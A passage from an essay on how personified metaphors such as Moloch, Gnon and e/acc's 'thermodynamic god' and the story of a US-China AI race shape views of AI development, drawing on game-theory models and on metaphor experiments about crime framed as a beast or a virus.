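insurrealist doubts that anyone could separate this enemy from the people he oppresses, because Moloch consists of their own incentives. There is also the question of who belongs to the humanity whose values the champion will enforce. insurrealist quotes a warning from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, that whoever fights in the name of humanity can deny that his enemies are human. Murderers and swindlers have values too, so somebody would have to draw a line.

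But Alexander's case for the gardener also rests on competitors outside the wall and on machines that can copy themselves, and Bostrom reached the idea of a singleton from similar premises without any demon. Personification doesn't force this conclusion either. The Goddess of Everything Else is as much a person as Moloch, and she wins by giving her sister's creatures better ways to multiply, without killing anyone. Still, the figure of Moloch makes a universal ruler easier to accept than the argument alone would, especially for someone who has just read a long essay about monsters.

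### Talking a race into existence

Belief in an AI race can do damage even if there is no race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore separates the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety.

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows how the story could cause the race. In their game of trust, where a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good, a state should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 70 per cent likely to be racing. An adviser who raises the state's estimate from 50 to 90 per cent changes its decision, though nothing about the rival has changed. In their prisoner's dilemma, the state races whatever the adviser says.

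Transformer traces the American story of an AI race with China to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention general intelligence or superintelligence, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the current race is mostly between American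 companies.

The story is useful to people who oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls their bargain a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public accepts risks to privacy and security now in exchange for a national lead that will let the country set the rules later. Moloch offers a similar bargain in Alexander's essay, but here politicians and companies make the offer.

The evidence that China is not racing is weaker than it looks. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build general intelligence, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to it. A government can also pursue a goal without publishing it. The sources for the claim that China is not racing also overlap, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article. Still, they make a good case that Washington was surer of a Chinese race than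 the evidence justified, and that declaring a race has consequences. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

Liv Boeree and Max Tegmark have told the story of Moloch, which is different from the story of a race with China, to slow AI down. Yet both stories lead people to believe that rivals will not stop, and in a game of trust that belief makes racing sensible. If the race is real, saying nothing would be no better, because people do not negotiate their way out of a trap they have not noticed. A speaker can also report how many of the competitors say they would stop if the others did.

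### The same process, with worshippers

Land recommended obedience to Gnon, a figure who represents much the same forces as Moloch. The effective accelerationists (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, have a similar deity, which they half-jokingly call the thermodynamic god. Their best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in 2023. The idea borrows from another physicist, Jeremy England, who has argued that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to organise itself in ways that use up more of that energy. Living things are good at this, and industrial civilisations are better. An early e/acc text concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and build larger and more intelligent civilisations as fast as they can.

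England's physics does not support that conclusion. A kilogram of wood that burns up in an hour gives off more than 4,000 watts, and a kilogram of living human a little over 1, so a god who only wanted energy used up would prefer bonfires to people. An accelerationist can answer that a civilisation looks for more fuel when a bonfire would go out, but so would a machine that turned one star after another into power for making paper clips. Even if the universe tended towards such machines, people would still have to decide whether to help, and Russell had already described the habit of skipping that decision.

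insurrealist offers a more careful account of what Land is doing. Most people start with a goal and then look for the means. Land, on this reading, starts with the means at hand and adopts whatever goal keeps the most options open, which is how a means becomes an end. This explains why runaway processes are so strong. It does not explain why anyone should side with them, since options are worth having only to someone who wants something.

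| Figure | Process | What its author advises |
|---|---|---|
| Azathoth (Yudkowsky) | Natural selection | Understand it and owe it nothing |
| Gnon (Land) | Selection, war and markets | Obey |
| Moloch (Alexander) | Competition that uses up shared values | Put a gardener in its place |
| Goddess of Everything Else (Alexander) | Competition that rewards cooperation | Follow her until the old drives are gone |
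| Thermodynamic god (e/acc) | Growth in the use of energy | Speed it up |

The processes in the table overlap heavily, but the advice ranges from fighting them to worshipping them because the writers value and expect different things. A writer who names a process after a demon has already condemned it, though readers who judge it differently can rename it.

### Beasts and viruses

Experiments can test whether such names change people's opinions on policy. The best-known are by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011) tested two metaphors for crime, a virus and a wild beast. They first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild beast. For the virus, everyone suggested finding the source and preventing its spread, while for the beast, everyone suggested capturing it and then caging or killing it.

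In five experiments, about 1,500 participants read a report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement. According to Discover's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*, 56 per cent of those who read about a virus did the same, and the rest proposed social reform. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, nearly all participants chose the statistics and only 3 per cent chose the metaphor. The metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, compared with differences of 8 or 9 points between political parties or between men and women.

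The effect shrank when readers chose from a list of policies. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that 55 to 60 per cent of choices matched the metaphor, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had no influence. The effect appeared even among readers who could not remember which metaphor they had seen.

Gerard Steen and colleagues followed up that study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments, added a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphors. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion had changed, and that one policy previously classified as reform now belonged under enforcement. If readers of "beast" are drawn to that policy, counting it as reform cancels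 out the effect. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it, they found the effect again. Their explanation may well be right, but they produced it after Steen's team had found no effect, and a result that depends on how one policy is classified cannot be very robust.

By the usual standards, a study needs about 100 readers per version to have a good chance of detecting a gap like the one in 2011. If 55 per cent of choices match the metaphor, the gap between versions is only 10 points, and a study needs nearly 400 per version.

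Later results are mixed. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) reports a successful replication. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021) found no overall effect of describing the pandemic as a war, though it found effects in some groups of people. Researchers who test enough groups will usually find an effect in at least one by chance. The studies suggest that a metaphor can nudge opinions on an unfamiliar problem, but probably by less than the first experiment indicated.

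No known experiment has tested the Moloch metaphor, but the work on beasts and viruses suggests a prediction. Alexander's essay contains two metaphors that call for different remedies: a river, which people manage by building canals, and a hungry god, whom they look for a way to kill. Readers might therefore prefer a King of the Lake if the fish farmers' problem is presented as Moloch, and a fine if it is presented as a river.

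The design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) would suit such a test. Its participants give their opinions before and after reading a packet that describes an AI system either as if it were a person or in neutral terms. Another group reads articles about severe risks, to check whether a single sitting can change opinions at all. For the lake example, researchers would need one version with a god, one with a river and one in plain terms. With 400 readers for each version, they could detect a difference of about 10 points.
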